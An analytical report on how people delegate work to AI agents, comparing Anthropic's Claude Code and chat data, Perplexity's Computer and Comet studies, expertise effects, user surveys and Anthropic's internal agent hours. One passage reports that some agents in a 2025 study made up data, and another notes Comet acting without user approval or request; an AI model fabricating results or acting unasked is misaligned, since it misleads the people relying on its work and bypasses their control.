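Anthropic published an early comparison in April 2025, when Claude Code was new. It took 500,000 coding-related interactions from one week, half from Claude Code and half from Claude.ai, and sorted them into its usual categories.

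| Pattern | Claude Code | Claude.ai, coding only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 43.8% | 27.5% | 16.3 points |
| Feedback loop | 35.8% | 21.3% | 14.5 points |
| Automation (both together) | 79% | 49% | about 30 points |

Nearly half of the gap comes from feedback loops, and this part is harder to interpret than the gap in directive use. An agent that runs its own tests doesn't need a person to paste in the errors, so one would expect fewer such loops in Claude Code. Anthropic defined the category here as task completion guided by environmental feedback. That definition also fits an agent reading its own test results, so the labelling model may have counted some of those. Anthropic, however, took the loops as a sign that people were still involved.

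Both samples were limited to coding, but the tasks could still differ widely, since a one-line formula and a new payment system both count as coding. The users differed too. Startup work made up about a third of Claude Code conversations, a much larger share than on Claude.ai, and Anthropic warned that it had probably captured early adopters. Anthropic also didn't break the results down by model. The 30-point difference could therefore reflect the tasks, the users, the models, the product or any mixture of them.

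### The comparison by type of output

In June 2026, Anthropic compared the products again, this time by what each conversation produced. It sorted outputs into more than 30 types, such as explanations, email drafts and apps, and rated how much Claude decided on its own, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 output types. The gap was 0.37 points across all conversations and 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets.

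About two thirds of the 0.37-point difference comes from people delegating the same tasks more fully in Claude Code, and the rest comes from a different mix of outputs.

| Output | Share of chats | Autonomy in chat | Share of agent sessions | Autonomy in agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 70% | 2.00 | 60% | 2.25 |
| Apps | 30% | 3.20 | 40% | 3.45 |
| Average | – | 2.36 | – | 2.73 |

Apps and explanations each score 0.25 points higher in the agent than in chat, and that part of the gap would remain if the mix of outputs were the same. Apps also score 1.2 points higher than explanations, and their share of the work is 10 percentage points larger in the agent, which adds 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12 points and brings the total gap to 0.37.

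The difference is clearest for blog posts and articles. Anthropic describes the requests for them as similar across products, but the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt, compared with 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation.

Better models explain some of the gap. Opus, the more capable line of models, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When only sessions on Sonnet models are compared, the gap shrinks from 0.37 to 0.26 points. Part of this smaller gap probably still comes from differences in the mix of outputs. If the mix accounts for a third of it, as in the full sample, a gap of about 0.17 points remains between people producing the same type of output with the same family of models. This rough estimate fits the chat logs, where the directive share stopped rising after August 2025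 although the models kept improving.

The practical size of a 0.37 gap is hard to judge. It covers about 9% of the scale's four-point range, and nobody has shown that a step from 2 to 3 means as much as a step from 4 to 5. A Claude Code transcript also lists every file the agent opened and every command it ran, so a model that rates transcripts may score it higher simply because it shows more activity. On the other hand, Cowork is itself an agent product, so grouping it with chat probably understates the gap between a pure chat window and an agent.

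### People choose the product

People choose which product to open, so this comparison is still not an experiment. A developer who has her project open in Claude Code might ask for a post announcing the new version. The project files supply the facts, and she may not care much about the wording. Someone writing an essay under his own name may spend 13 rounds on it because he does care about the wording. Anthropic's classifier would put both tasks in the same category. If the two people swapped products, each might work much as before.

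*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of two products from the AI search company Perplexity, includes a simple model of this choice. Each way of working has a fixed cost *f* for every task and a cost *m* for every step, so a task with *s* steps costs *f* + *ms*. The agent's fixed cost is higher because the person has to specify the job and check the result. Its cost per step is lower because the person no longer carries out the steps. The agent becomes the cheaper choice when the number of steps exceeds

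*s\** = (*f*<sub>agent</sub> − *f*<sub>chat</sub>) / (*m*<sub>chat</sub> − *m*<sub>agent</sub>).

Suppose a chat takes 2 minutes to set up and 3 minutes of the person's time per step, while an agent takes 12 minutes to brief and check and 1 minute per step. The agent saves time on jobs of more than (12 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 5 steps. A three-step job takes 11 minutes by chat and 15 with the agent, while a ten-step job takes 32 minutes by chat and 22 with the agent.

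People who choose sensibly will take their longer jobs to the agent, even if its design doesn't affect how they work. Anthropic would then find longer jobs in Claude Code for almost every type of output, and some of what looks like more delegation of the same task would come from differences between the tasks.

The threshold calculation also shows why the effects of product and model quality are hard to separate. If a more reliable model cuts briefing and checking time from 12 minutes to 6, the threshold falls from five steps to two, and people start giving the agent jobs they used to do in chat. The data would show only the people who switch because of the better model, and they would look like people who prefer the agent.

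### Nearly the same request, sent twice

The Perplexity study gets closer to an experiment by comparing the same users' sessions in two products. Perplexity Search answers questions and cites its sources. Perplexity Computer, released in February 2026, is a general-purpose agent that can browse, write code, create documents and act in connected services. The researchers found 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same user opened with almost the same request in both products. They kept only pairs with a similarity score above 0.99, where 1 is an exact match.

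Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds, a 48-fold difference, although users had typed nearly the same words into both. This is good evidence that a product can change how much of a job the machine takes on, but Computer may also run on different models from Search.

The pairs may not be typical requests, because people rarely send the same message to two products without a reason. One obvious reason is that the first answer fell short. If many of these users tried Search first and then turned to Computer, the pairs would include unusually many jobs that suit an agent. Yang acknowledges a related limit in a summary also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*. The matching covers only Computer requests that have a close counterpart in Search.

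In a sample of 1,000 matched sessions with more than one message, Computer users' follow-ups also contained fewer step-by-step directions than Search users' and more requests to check or extend the work. After a Search answer, the sales manager might ask how to remove duplicate rows. With Computer, she would step in later in the job and might ask whether the regional totals match the original file, or tell the agent to do the same for the previous quarter.

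The study's best-known result, that Computer cuts the time for a matched task from 269 minutes to 36, is much weaker evidence. The 269 minutes is an estimate of how long a person with Search would take to do every other step by hand. The 36 minutes appears to be the 26 minutes of machine work plus 10 minutes that the researchers assumed for human oversight. Yang reports that the cost advantage would remain even if oversight took much longer, but nobody measured how long users spent checking.

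PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the four authors work for Perplexity. It also questions the finding that users were dissatisfied with 1.3% of Computer queries and 2.9% of Search queries. The researchers judged dissatisfaction from the user's next message, so someone who accepts a polished report with a mistake in it counts as satisfied.

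Independent research gives a less favourable picture of the time needed to check AI work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks. The agents took 88% to 97% less time but produced lower-quality work, and some of them made up data. Workers who used AI for parts of their usual process became 24.3% more efficient, while those who automated work with AI were slowed down by 17.7%, mostly because they had to verify and debug the results. Better agents released since then may have changed this balance.

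Delegating to Computer did not seem to replace conversation. Yang compared people who had started using Computer with similar people who had not, and found that the first group went on to send more Search queries per day. One explanation is that the agent frees up time for small questions. But a demanding project could also lead someone both to take up Computer and to search more, and matching users on past behaviour can't rule that out.

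### More machine work with more human turns

Within chat and Cowork, Claude does more when people do more. Work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. Anthropic found that the best-paid group's conversations have 1.53 times as many turns and 1.34 times as much output per turn, so the extra turns contribute more to the doubling than the longer outputs.

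Anthropic concludes that the pattern looks more like AI complementing labour than displacing it. That is a fair description of these conversations, but more turns don't necessarily mean more useful involvement, since a user may reply five times because the model keeps making mistakes. The wages are also based on the task rather than the user, so a shop owner's request for a marketing plan is counted at a marketing manager's wage.

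Tasks from better-paid jobs tend to use more computation, but this link is also loose. Differences in the type of output explain about 44% of it, because people doing those tasks more often ask for things like apps. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

The extra turns on well-paid work may also depend on the use of a chat window. Blog posts take 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code, so the difference might shrink if people moved well-paid work to an agent. Anthropic didn't report the same wage comparison for Claude Code.

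### Who uses browser agents, and for what

Most of the evidence so far is about coding. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of an agent for general use. It examines Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose built-in assistant can click, type and send messages on the user's behalf. The data run from July to October 2025 and cover millions of users and hundreds of millions of queries, but no business accounts. The study counts a query as agentic only if the assistant took control of the browser or acted in another application, so a plain web search doesn't qualify.

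| Topic | Share of agentic queries | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 36% | Edit a document, manage account settings, sort email |
| Learning and research | 21% | Help with exercises, summarise research |
| Media | 16% | Search social media posts, find videos |
| Shopping | 10% | Find and compare products |

Personal use accounted for 55% of these queries, work for 30% and education for 16%. The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9%. Although the agent could act for people, they often used it to read. Six of the ten most common tasks were searching for something or summarising it, and buying things was not among the ten.

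Software engineers made 15% of agentic queries, more than any other occupational group, but less than 2% of all agentic queries took place on GitHub. The engineers probably used other tools for code and the browser agent for everything else. On Anthropic's API, by contrast, nearly half of tool calls were for software engineering.

People who had Comet from the first day were 4% of users but made 19% of agentic queries. On average, they each made nine times as many as people who joined when it opened to everyone in October. Use per person was also higher in richer countries. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that such research focuses on US-based platforms, with little evidence from Chinese ones.

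Comet also shows how a product can encourage delegation. The user doesn't have to choose the agent, because a classifier predicts from the query and the open page whether the user wants something done and, if so, hands control of the browser to the agent. The classifier's precision is 0.90, so the user had not asked for about one in ten of these handovers.

The same job may need the user's approval in one agent product but not in another. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Comet carries on by itself once started, while ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. Websites also limit what people can delegate. PPC Land reports that in March 2026 a federal court blocked Comet's agents from password-protected Amazon accounts.

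Yang and colleagues warn against using their results to measure the balance between automation and augmentation. A student may have the agent find three articles and then write the essay herself, but the log would show only a delegated search.

### General-purpose agents in 2026

People use Perplexity Computer for larger jobs than they typically give Comet. In a sample of 100,000 queries from Computer's first three months, research and analysis made up 26% and creating documents and other assets 19%. About a third of the expected outputs were things like spreadsheets, websites and code. The study reports that cumulative queries reached 84 times the first week's total. Because that figure adds up about 13 weeks of queries, the average week had about six and a half times as many as the first.

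Most of OpenAI's customers still don't use its agent, Codex. Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active individual users had used it in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users with business accounts. Yet Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens for individual users, which is at least 20 times as much output per user as ChatGPT produced.

The two kinds of product are also becoming harder to distinguish, because some chat windows now do a little of what agents do. In the week before 11 June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one tool. Comparisons by product will therefore become less informative over time.

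### How often agents finish unaided

Neither Perplexity study reports how many jobs the agents completed correctly. The closest figure is Yang's finding that Computer paused at least once to ask for permission or information in 38% of sessions, compared with 0.8% for Search. A session without such a pause can still produce the wrong answer.

Tests with known answers fill part of this gap, and the results depend heavily on the task. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested browser agents on an online survey in February 2026. Perplexity's agent completed a basic version in all ten attempts. When the instructions also gave the agents opinions to express, Claude's and Perplexity's agents each completed the survey in nine of ten attempts.

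Agents usually failed at some part of harder tasks. *CAP* (2026) tested commercial browser agents on tasks that involve several websites, careful reading of pages and complex actions. Comet did best, completing an average of 48% of each task, but it fully succeeded on only 6% of them. It often got the intermediate steps right but failed to combine them in its final answer.

*EverydayBench* (2026) tested Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, on 25 everyday digital jobs. The agent passed eight of them, or 32%, whether it could operate a browser or only search. With so few tasks, the true rate could be nearly 20 points higher or lower, and newer models may do better. Its average score was about 78 out of 100. An agent can score well on average and still fail most jobs. If a job has five requirements and the agent meets each one 78% of the time, it will meet all five only about 29% of the time.

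Giving a desktop agent only short tasks reduces the risk of failure less than one might expect. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer and estimated how long each task would take a skilled person. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76% were hard for the agents. But so were 44% of those that would take less than half an hour, often because the agent had to read a crowded screen or respond to changes on it. METR's time horizons come largely from software tasks, where length is a much better guide to whether an agent will succeed than it is for desktop tasks.

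## Whether heavier users delegate more

People who use the same product for similar work still differ in how much they delegate. Heavier users might delegate more, since they have had more chances to learn what the model can do. The evidence is mixed because "heavier" can mean several things. People in countries with more Claude use per person delegate less, and so do people who signed up for the chat product longer ago. In coding sessions, people who know more about the task get more work from the agent with each prompt. None of these comparisons uses the most obvious measure of heavy use, the number of chats or sessions a person has in a month.

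### Countries with more use per person

Appel and colleagues used IP addresses to assign the August 2025 conversations they studied to countries. They then divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population (ages 15 to 64). A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Singapore scored 4.57, the United States 3.62 and India 0.27.

Countries with high scores had lower automation shares. Part of the difference could come from the kinds of work people bring. More than half of Indian use was coding, compared with about a third worldwide, and coding chats are more automated than most. So the researchers first calculated the automation share each country would have if its people automated each task at the worldwide rate. Suppose half of a country's chats are about coding and half are about writing. If 60% of coding chats and 35% of writing chats are automated worldwide,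 the country's expected share is 47.5%. If its actual share is 52%, people there automate more than expected for their mix of tasks.

The researchers then used regression to remove whatever the expected share could predict in both the actual automation share and the usage score, and compared what remained. For each additional point on the usage score, the automation share was about 3.1 percentage points lower. For two countries whose usage scores differ as much as those of India and the United States, that is a difference of about 10 percentage points. The relationship accounted for 39% of the remaining variation in automation between countries, so countries with similar usage scores still differed a good deal. The comparison included only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample.

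This pattern is clear across countries, but it is weak evidence about individuals. The usage score combines how many people use Claude with how much each of them uses it, so a country can score high because many people use it a little. In the invented example below, each country has 100 adults.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Total chats | Automation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 people, 5 chats each, 35% automated | 20 people, 20 chats each, 45% automated | 700 | 41% |
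| South | 10 people, 5 chats each, 50% automated | 5 people, 20 chats each, 60% automated | 150 | 57% |

In both countries, heavy users automate more than light users, by 10 points. The North uses the model nearly five times as much per adult as the South but has a much lower automation share. The average user in the South is slightly heavier, with 10 chats to the North's 8.75. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the last two columns that heavy users prefer to collaborate.

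In Utah, heavy use and delegation went together. Its usage score relative to other American states was 3.78, second only to the District of Columbia. Appel and colleagues found that a notable part of the state's traffic might come from coordinated abuse, and that the state's directive share was much higher than average. They ran checks and believe that this activity doesn't drive their results. Still, a few accounts that send instructions in bulk can make a place appear to both use AI heavily and delegate heavily.

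Income is the obvious rival explanation for the pattern across countries. A country's income per working-age person predicts about 70% of the variation in the usage score (both on logarithmic scales), so almost any difference between rich and poor countries could be behind the difference in automation. One candidate is the share of people's work that AI can do. In the survey that Anthropic published in June 2026, respondents in high-income countries put that share about 10 percentage points lower than respondents elsewhere did. People have more reason to hand over whole tasks if AI can do more of their job from start to finish, however often they use it.

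Appel and colleagues guessed instead that the early adopters in each country automate more and still make up most of the users where adoption is low. Anthropic's later data on long-standing users are evidence against this.

### People who have used the chat product longer

In the February 2026 sample, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had fewer directive chats than newer users. The rest of the comparison is in the notes in *Anthropic Economic Index report 5*.

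| | Newer users | Six months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Work use | 41.6% | 48.9% |
| Personal use | 44.3% | 40.3% |
| Autonomy left to Claude (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.40 |
| Successful conversations | 66.7% | 73.1% |

Every other kind of chat is more common among long-standing users, with the largest differences in task iteration and learning. The automation share is 49.8% for newer users and 41.5% for long-standing users.

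Long-standing users hand over fewer whole tasks than newer users, but the autonomy row shows that they leave Claude almost exactly as much to decide. A one-line translation request hands over a whole task but leaves little to judgement. Someone who revises a grant application over eight messages may let Claude choose the structure and most of the wording.

The two groups also bring different work. The schooling needed to understand a person's prompts rises by almost a year for each additional year since sign-up. AI research, manuscript revision and startup fundraising are among the requests that come from the longest-standing Claude users, while haikus, sports scores and party food are typical of newcomers. Some of the 8.7-point gap in directive use must come from these differences, because the comparison doesn't adjust for them. The split between work and other uses can explain only a little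 of the gap. Even if chats outside work were 30 points more likely to be directive, a very large difference, moving 7.3% of chats from one category to the other would account for only 2.2 points. Finer differences between tasks could account for more.

Anthropic did carefully adjust its comparison of success rates. Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and in a simple regression, long-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. (The 10% higher success rate in Anthropic's summary is the relative difference between 73.1% and 66.7%.) The gap fell to about 3 points when the researchers compared only people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a particular company. It was about 4 points when they also held constant the model, the country and whether the chat was for work.

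So long-standing users don't succeed more often just because they bring easier tasks or choose better models. But the adjusted results still compare different people in the same week, so they can't show that anyone improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* overstates the finding by presenting the gap as proof that skill improves with practice. Anthropic says the gap could also exist because the first people to sign up may have been more technical from the start, or because people who got poor results may have left.

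A gap of this size could arise solely because less successful users quit. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half succeed in 80% of their chats and half in 54%, for an average of 67%. Over the next six months, only 33 people quit, all from the less successful half. If everyone has the same number of chats, the 67 who remain have a success rate of 73.4%, although none of them has improved. To produce Anthropic's adjusted gap of 4 points, about half of the less successful group would have to quit.

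The same process could explain the difference in style. If people who type one instruction and accept whatever comes back are often disappointed, more of them will leave, and the remaining users will look more collaborative. Long-standing users may also have moved the tasks they delegate entirely to Claude Code, which this comparison doesn't cover. To separate the effect of practice from that of departures, Anthropic would have to follow the same accounts from sign-up, including those that become inactive. It expects to distinguish these explanations better over time.

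Time since sign-up is also a weak measure of heavy use, because the long-standing group includes anyone who joined a year ago and asks one question a month, but excludes anyone who joined in December and works with Claude all day.

### People who know more about the task

Claude Code sessions give the opposite result. For its June 2026 study, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise at the task on five levels, from novice to expert. Each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session.

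Expertise here means expertise in the task, not the person's profession. In Anthropic's examples, a senior engineer asking her first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert. The accountant tells Claude exactly which rules a script for reconciling the books must apply, and catches the odd month-end case that it gets wrong.

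A large part of the difference in actions comes from other things that vary with expertise. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the task's value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Four steps of 9% compound to 41%, which would raise the novice's five actions to about seven. The same calculation for output gives roughly 980 words, still far below 3,200. The adjusted effect is clear, but much smaller than the popular comparison of 5 with 12 suggests.

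Expert sessions also succeed more often. By the strictest measure, verified success, a session counts only if Claude judges it successful and there is hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. All the rates below compare sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject.

| | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
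| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned, among sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit. Training as a programmer matters less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

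The gap in verified success may partly reflect working habits. A novice who gets a working script and closes the window leaves no commit or passing test, so her success goes unverified. The gap in partial success, a measure less prone to this problem, is 14 points.

Comparisons of troubled sessions need caution for a different reason. Experts run into trouble less often, and when they do, their tasks are worth about twice as much as those on which novices get stuck. Anthropic says this may explain part of the gap in how well people recover. But harder problems should make recovery less likely, so if anything the comparison probably understates the experts' advantage.

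The more serious weakness is the expertise rating. Claude rates expertise from the same transcript it uses to judge success, based on how precisely people give directions, what they ask it to check, and whether they correct Claude or Claude corrects them. A smooth session may therefore make the user look more expert than she is. If Claude has to keep correcting her, she will look like a novice, and the session is also more likely to fail. A rating made before the session, from a test or a work history, would avoid this problem. The inferred occupations come closest to such an outside measure, and they show much smaller differences.

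### How skill can raise delegation and control together

In the discount-code example, the developer made two of the three planning decisions and left the time zone to the agent. A developer who knew the shop better might have written, "Reject expired codes. They run out at midnight shop time, so test one that a customer in Chicago uses at 11 p.m." She would then have made all three planning decisions, and the agent would still have made every decision about how to write the code.

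Her longer prompt also lets the agent do more on its own. The prompt gives it a test that shows whether the work is right, so it can find and fix its own mistakes without asking her. She can add a second job to the same prompt, such as applying the rule to gift cards, because she knows the two belong together. The agent might then take 20 actions instead of ten. She has delegated more of the execution while making more of the decisions herself.

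A novice who types "checkout is broken" has kept very little control, even if the agent stops after five actions, because he doesn't know what to ask next and may not recognise a wrong answer. His short turns are a sign that he has little to tell the agent, and sending messages more often doesn't mean he supervises it more closely.

This would also reconcile the coding result with the chat result. In chat, a careful person puts her knowledge into follow-up messages, which the labelling model classifies as task iteration. In Claude Code, she can put much of the same knowledge into the first prompt, and the record shows a long run of actions. People with more experience of Claude Code also use auto-approve more often, which fits this explanation.

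Some evidence counts against the claim that experts keep control of the plan. Claude took the most actions per prompt in sessions where it also made most of the planning decisions, so long runs often go with less human control. The study's main text doesn't show how users and Claude divide planning decisions at each level of expertise, which would settle the matter. Until that breakdown is published, the claim rests mainly on how Claude rates expertise, because the rating itself takes into account whether users give precise directions and correct mistakes.

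### What heavy delegators think about their work

In a survey launched in April 2026, Anthropic measured how much each person delegates and examined what else is true of the people who delegate most. It invited a random sample of Claude users, then linked each respondent's answers to up to 20 randomly chosen chat, Cowork and Claude Code sessions from mid-May to early June. Excluding people with fewer than five sessions left a linked sample of about 9,700.

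Heavy delegators were more optimistic about how AI would affect their work over the next year. The survey asked about pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction. On all six, people with a higher automation share were more likely to expect a positive effect, and the difference was largest for pay and finding a job. They were more optimistic even though they also said AI could do more of their work, both now and in a year's time.

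The link may be somewhat stronger than it looks, because 20 sessions give only a rough idea of someone's habits, and this kind of random error makes a relationship look flatter. If a person automates half of her work, her share in a random sample of 20 sessions will typically miss the true figure by about 11 points. The standard deviation of people's measured shares is about 22 points, judging by how Anthropic reports its gender comparison. Chance therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation among people with all 20 sessions, and more among people with fewer.

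Anthropic suggests two reasons why heavy delegators think AI can do more. Handing over whole tasks may show people what the model can finish, or people who already think the model is capable may be more willing to trust it with a whole task. Either reason could also explain their optimism about pay and jobs, and a third possibility is that heavy delegators already benefit more. Among all respondents, 86% reported gains in speed, 82% in scope and 69% in quality.

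Anthropic tested whether enthusiasm explains the optimism by controlling for how long people had been on Claude.ai, assuming that enthusiasts sign up early. The results barely changed, but the test is weak. In the February chat data, people who had signed up earlier wrote fewer directive chats, so early sign-up doesn't identify people who are eager to delegate. Controlling for sign-up date would therefore leave the link in place even if enthusiasm fully explained it.

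The timing of the data also doesn't show whether people's opinions or their habits came first. The survey opened in April and the sampled sessions date from mid-May onward, so some people may have answered before any of their sampled sessions took place, but their habits were probably much the same in April.

Answers on six very different subjects all move in the same direction, which hints slightly that they reflect a generally favourable view of AI, a simpler explanation than the effects of delegation. Finishing whole tasks with Claude might well teach someone that she can take on more work and charge more for it, but it's harder to see how it would teach her that AI will improve human interaction at work. People who work in Claude Code also have higher automation shares because of the product itself, and its users include many programmers, whose prospects may differ from other people's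 for reasons unrelated to delegation.

Overall, 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and 57% said it made their skills more valuable. The belief about skills became more common as the automation share rose, but reported learning stayed roughly flat. Anthropic takes this as a sign that delegating heavily doesn't make people learn less, but accepts that skills could erode without people noticing.

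Heavy delegators report learning as much from AI as other users do, but they may actually be learning less. If they are enthusiasts who rate AI favourably on nearly everything else, they would probably overstate what they learn from it too. Experiments on skill loss are a better guide than self-reports because they test what people can do without the model.

The sample lacks people who handed work over to Claude, had bad results and stopped using it, as well as people who use it only occasionally. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics and 23% in management. Only 12% were women. After adjustment for occupation, women's automation share was 7.3 points lower than men's, and Claude Code's share of their sessions was 6.3 points lower. Women also spent more active time in chat than men, so by that measure they were the heavier users even though they delegated less.

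The table gives the direction and strength of each relationship.

| Meaning of "heavier" | Direction | Size | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More Claude use per person in a country | Less delegation | Automation share 3.1 points lower per point of the usage score | Moderate for countries, very weak for individuals |
| At least six months since sign-up, in chat | Less delegation | 8.7 points fewer directive chats, but equal autonomy | Good for the difference, weak for practice as its cause |
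| More expertise at the task, in Claude Code | More work per prompt | 5 actions for novices and 12 for experts; 9% per level after controls | Moderate, because the rating overlaps with success |
| More optimism about AI and one's own work | More delegation | Largest for pay and finding a job | Moderate for the link, weak for its cause |

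## Records and interviews from workplaces

Employers can learn things about delegation that a vendor can't get from its customers' logs. They know what their staff finished, whom they hired and how long people spent in meetings, and they can ask staff why they handed over one task and kept another. But the coverage is narrow, and the two fullest studies come from Anthropic, whose staff build the product they use, get new models early and have more reason than most to think well of it.

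### Anthropic's engineers in 2025

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also used its own software to label 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year.

| Internal Claude Code transcripts | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average task difficulty (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
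| Average longest run of consecutive tool calls | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Average number of human turns (messages from the person) | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Share building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Share designing or planning code | 1.0% | 9.9% |

The rise from 9.8 to 21.2 is in the average length of each transcript's longest run of tool calls. Anthropic's summary describes this as Claude Code generally handling around 20 actions before it needs a person, but a session with runs of 2, 5, 21 and 4 tool calls counts as 21, although its average run is 8. So the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic's engineers gave Claude twice as much freedom as the public, whose sessions average about ten actions per prompt.

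The longest run also grows when people bring bigger jobs, and writing a new feature usually takes more steps than explaining a file. But bigger jobs should also need more messages, and the number of messages per transcript fell by a third. The longer runs and fewer messages together are good evidence that engineers were giving Claude more to do at a time. However, engineers may also have started opening a new session for each job, which would lower the number of messages per transcript without changing how often they stepped in. Anthropic's sampling can't rule this out because it doesn't measure the total volume of work.

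In the survey, the engineers said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work to it.

### How heavy use and little full delegation fit together

An engineer who works 40 hours a week and uses Claude in 59% of her work uses it for about 24 hours. If she can fully delegate 10% of her work, that accounts for 4 of those 24 hours. In the other 20, she works with Claude or gives it a task and checks the result. Even at 20%, the top of the range, she would fully delegate only a third of the work that involves Claude.

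The two questions also set very different standards. Asking Claude a single question can count as using it for a task, while full delegation can mean accepting the result without any check, although Anthropic notes that some respondents may have allowed for light oversight. The developer in the online shop probably wouldn't call the discount-code fix fully delegated if she read every changed line before releasing it, even though the agent made the whole fix after one message.

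In the interviews, engineers said they handed over work that was easy to check. One praised Claude for everything where "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". They also gave it self-contained parts of a project, throwaway code, boring jobs, and simple problems in areas they didn't know well. They kept high-level design and decisions that depended on knowing the organisation. They often kept small jobs too. One engineer rarely used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes, and another found that explaining how the team's code worked could take more effort than doing the task. The Perplexity study's model of when people choose an agent includes this fixed effort of briefing it.

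Engineers prefer to give Claude work they can easily check, which is harder in areas they don't know well. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior colleague might suggest. Someone without that engineer's experience could have accepted it. For this reason, some engineers use Claude only where they can follow everything it does. Others let it try any coding problem first.

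Engineers said they kept design work for themselves, but the share of transcripts involving design and planning grew from 1% to almost 10%. Both can be true, since an engineer can ask an AI system for three possible designs, then choose one or reject them all. Many engineers also said that the work they kept for themselves changed with each better model.

Respondents estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, which comes to roughly 16% of all their work. Their examples included dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that weren't worth doing by hand. Use of Claude could therefore grow a good deal without replacing much of the work engineers already did.

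On average, people reported spending slightly less time on each kind of task and producing much more, but some spent significantly more time because they had to clean up Claude's code or work out how it functioned. Several worried that they would lose the skills they needed to supervise Claude, and some now occasionally solve a problem by hand to stay in practice.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was not anonymous, since the first item on the questionnaire was the respondent's name. Respondents reported past use in bands 20 points wide, so the averages are approximate. About half of them answered a post in internal chat channels. The researchers recruited the rest by writing to employees directly, and 31% of those employees replied. Keen users answering their employer about its own product probably overstated how much they used it and how much it helped. The same pressures should have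 raised the share of work they said they could delegate, which makes the low share they reported more believable.

### What an agent hour measures

By Anthropic's second study, in October 2026, the company's AI agents were working longer hours than its employees. Wilmers and colleagues used employment records, logs, calendars, staff surveys and 17 interviews. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, two of the four authors are economists at Anthropic, one is a professor at MIT's business school and one works at the software company Atlassian.

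Agent hours passed human hours in March 2026. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, that comparison includes both interactive agents, which an employee directs, and autonomous ones. The August ratio of six agent hours to each employee hour counts only interactive agents, so including autonomous ones would make it higher.

An agent hour is an hour of running time by one agent or subagent, including the time it spends generating text and using tools. Anthropic adds up the hours of all of them, even when they run at the same moment, and leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. It doesn't time its employees but assumes that each works 40 hours a week, as Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains. For one employee, the count could work out like this:

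| What runs during the week | Agent hours | Per employee hour |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for half of each working day | 20 | 0.5 |
| One agent day and night | 168 | 4.2 |
| Six agents throughout working hours | 240 | 6 |
| Two agents for 17 hours every day | 238 | about 6 |

One agent per employee can't produce a ratio of six, because a week has only 168 hours. Either many employees run several agents at once or a smaller number run a great many. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives some support to the second possibility, reporting a ratio of 19 to 1 in Anthropic's research departments. If those departments held a fifth of the staff (a hypothetical share), everyone else would average less than three.

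Parallel agents can also raise the ratio when people hand over the same amount of work. A job that takes one agent six hours counts as six agent hours. Six subagents might finish it in one hour, which would still count as six agent hours, or more if each had to read the same files first. A model that runs twice as fast would halve the count. The ratio also depends on the assumed working week. If employees actually work 50 hours, six to one becomes 4.8 to one.

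The ratio therefore doesn't show that agents do six times as much work as people, as Diario TI points out. Between December 2025 and May 2026, code commits per engineer rose 5.1-fold, contracts per legal employee 3.1-fold, deals per salesperson 1.7-fold and invoices per accounts employee 1.4-fold. Commits are also the easiest of these to multiply, since an engineer or an agent can save the same change as one commit or as five.

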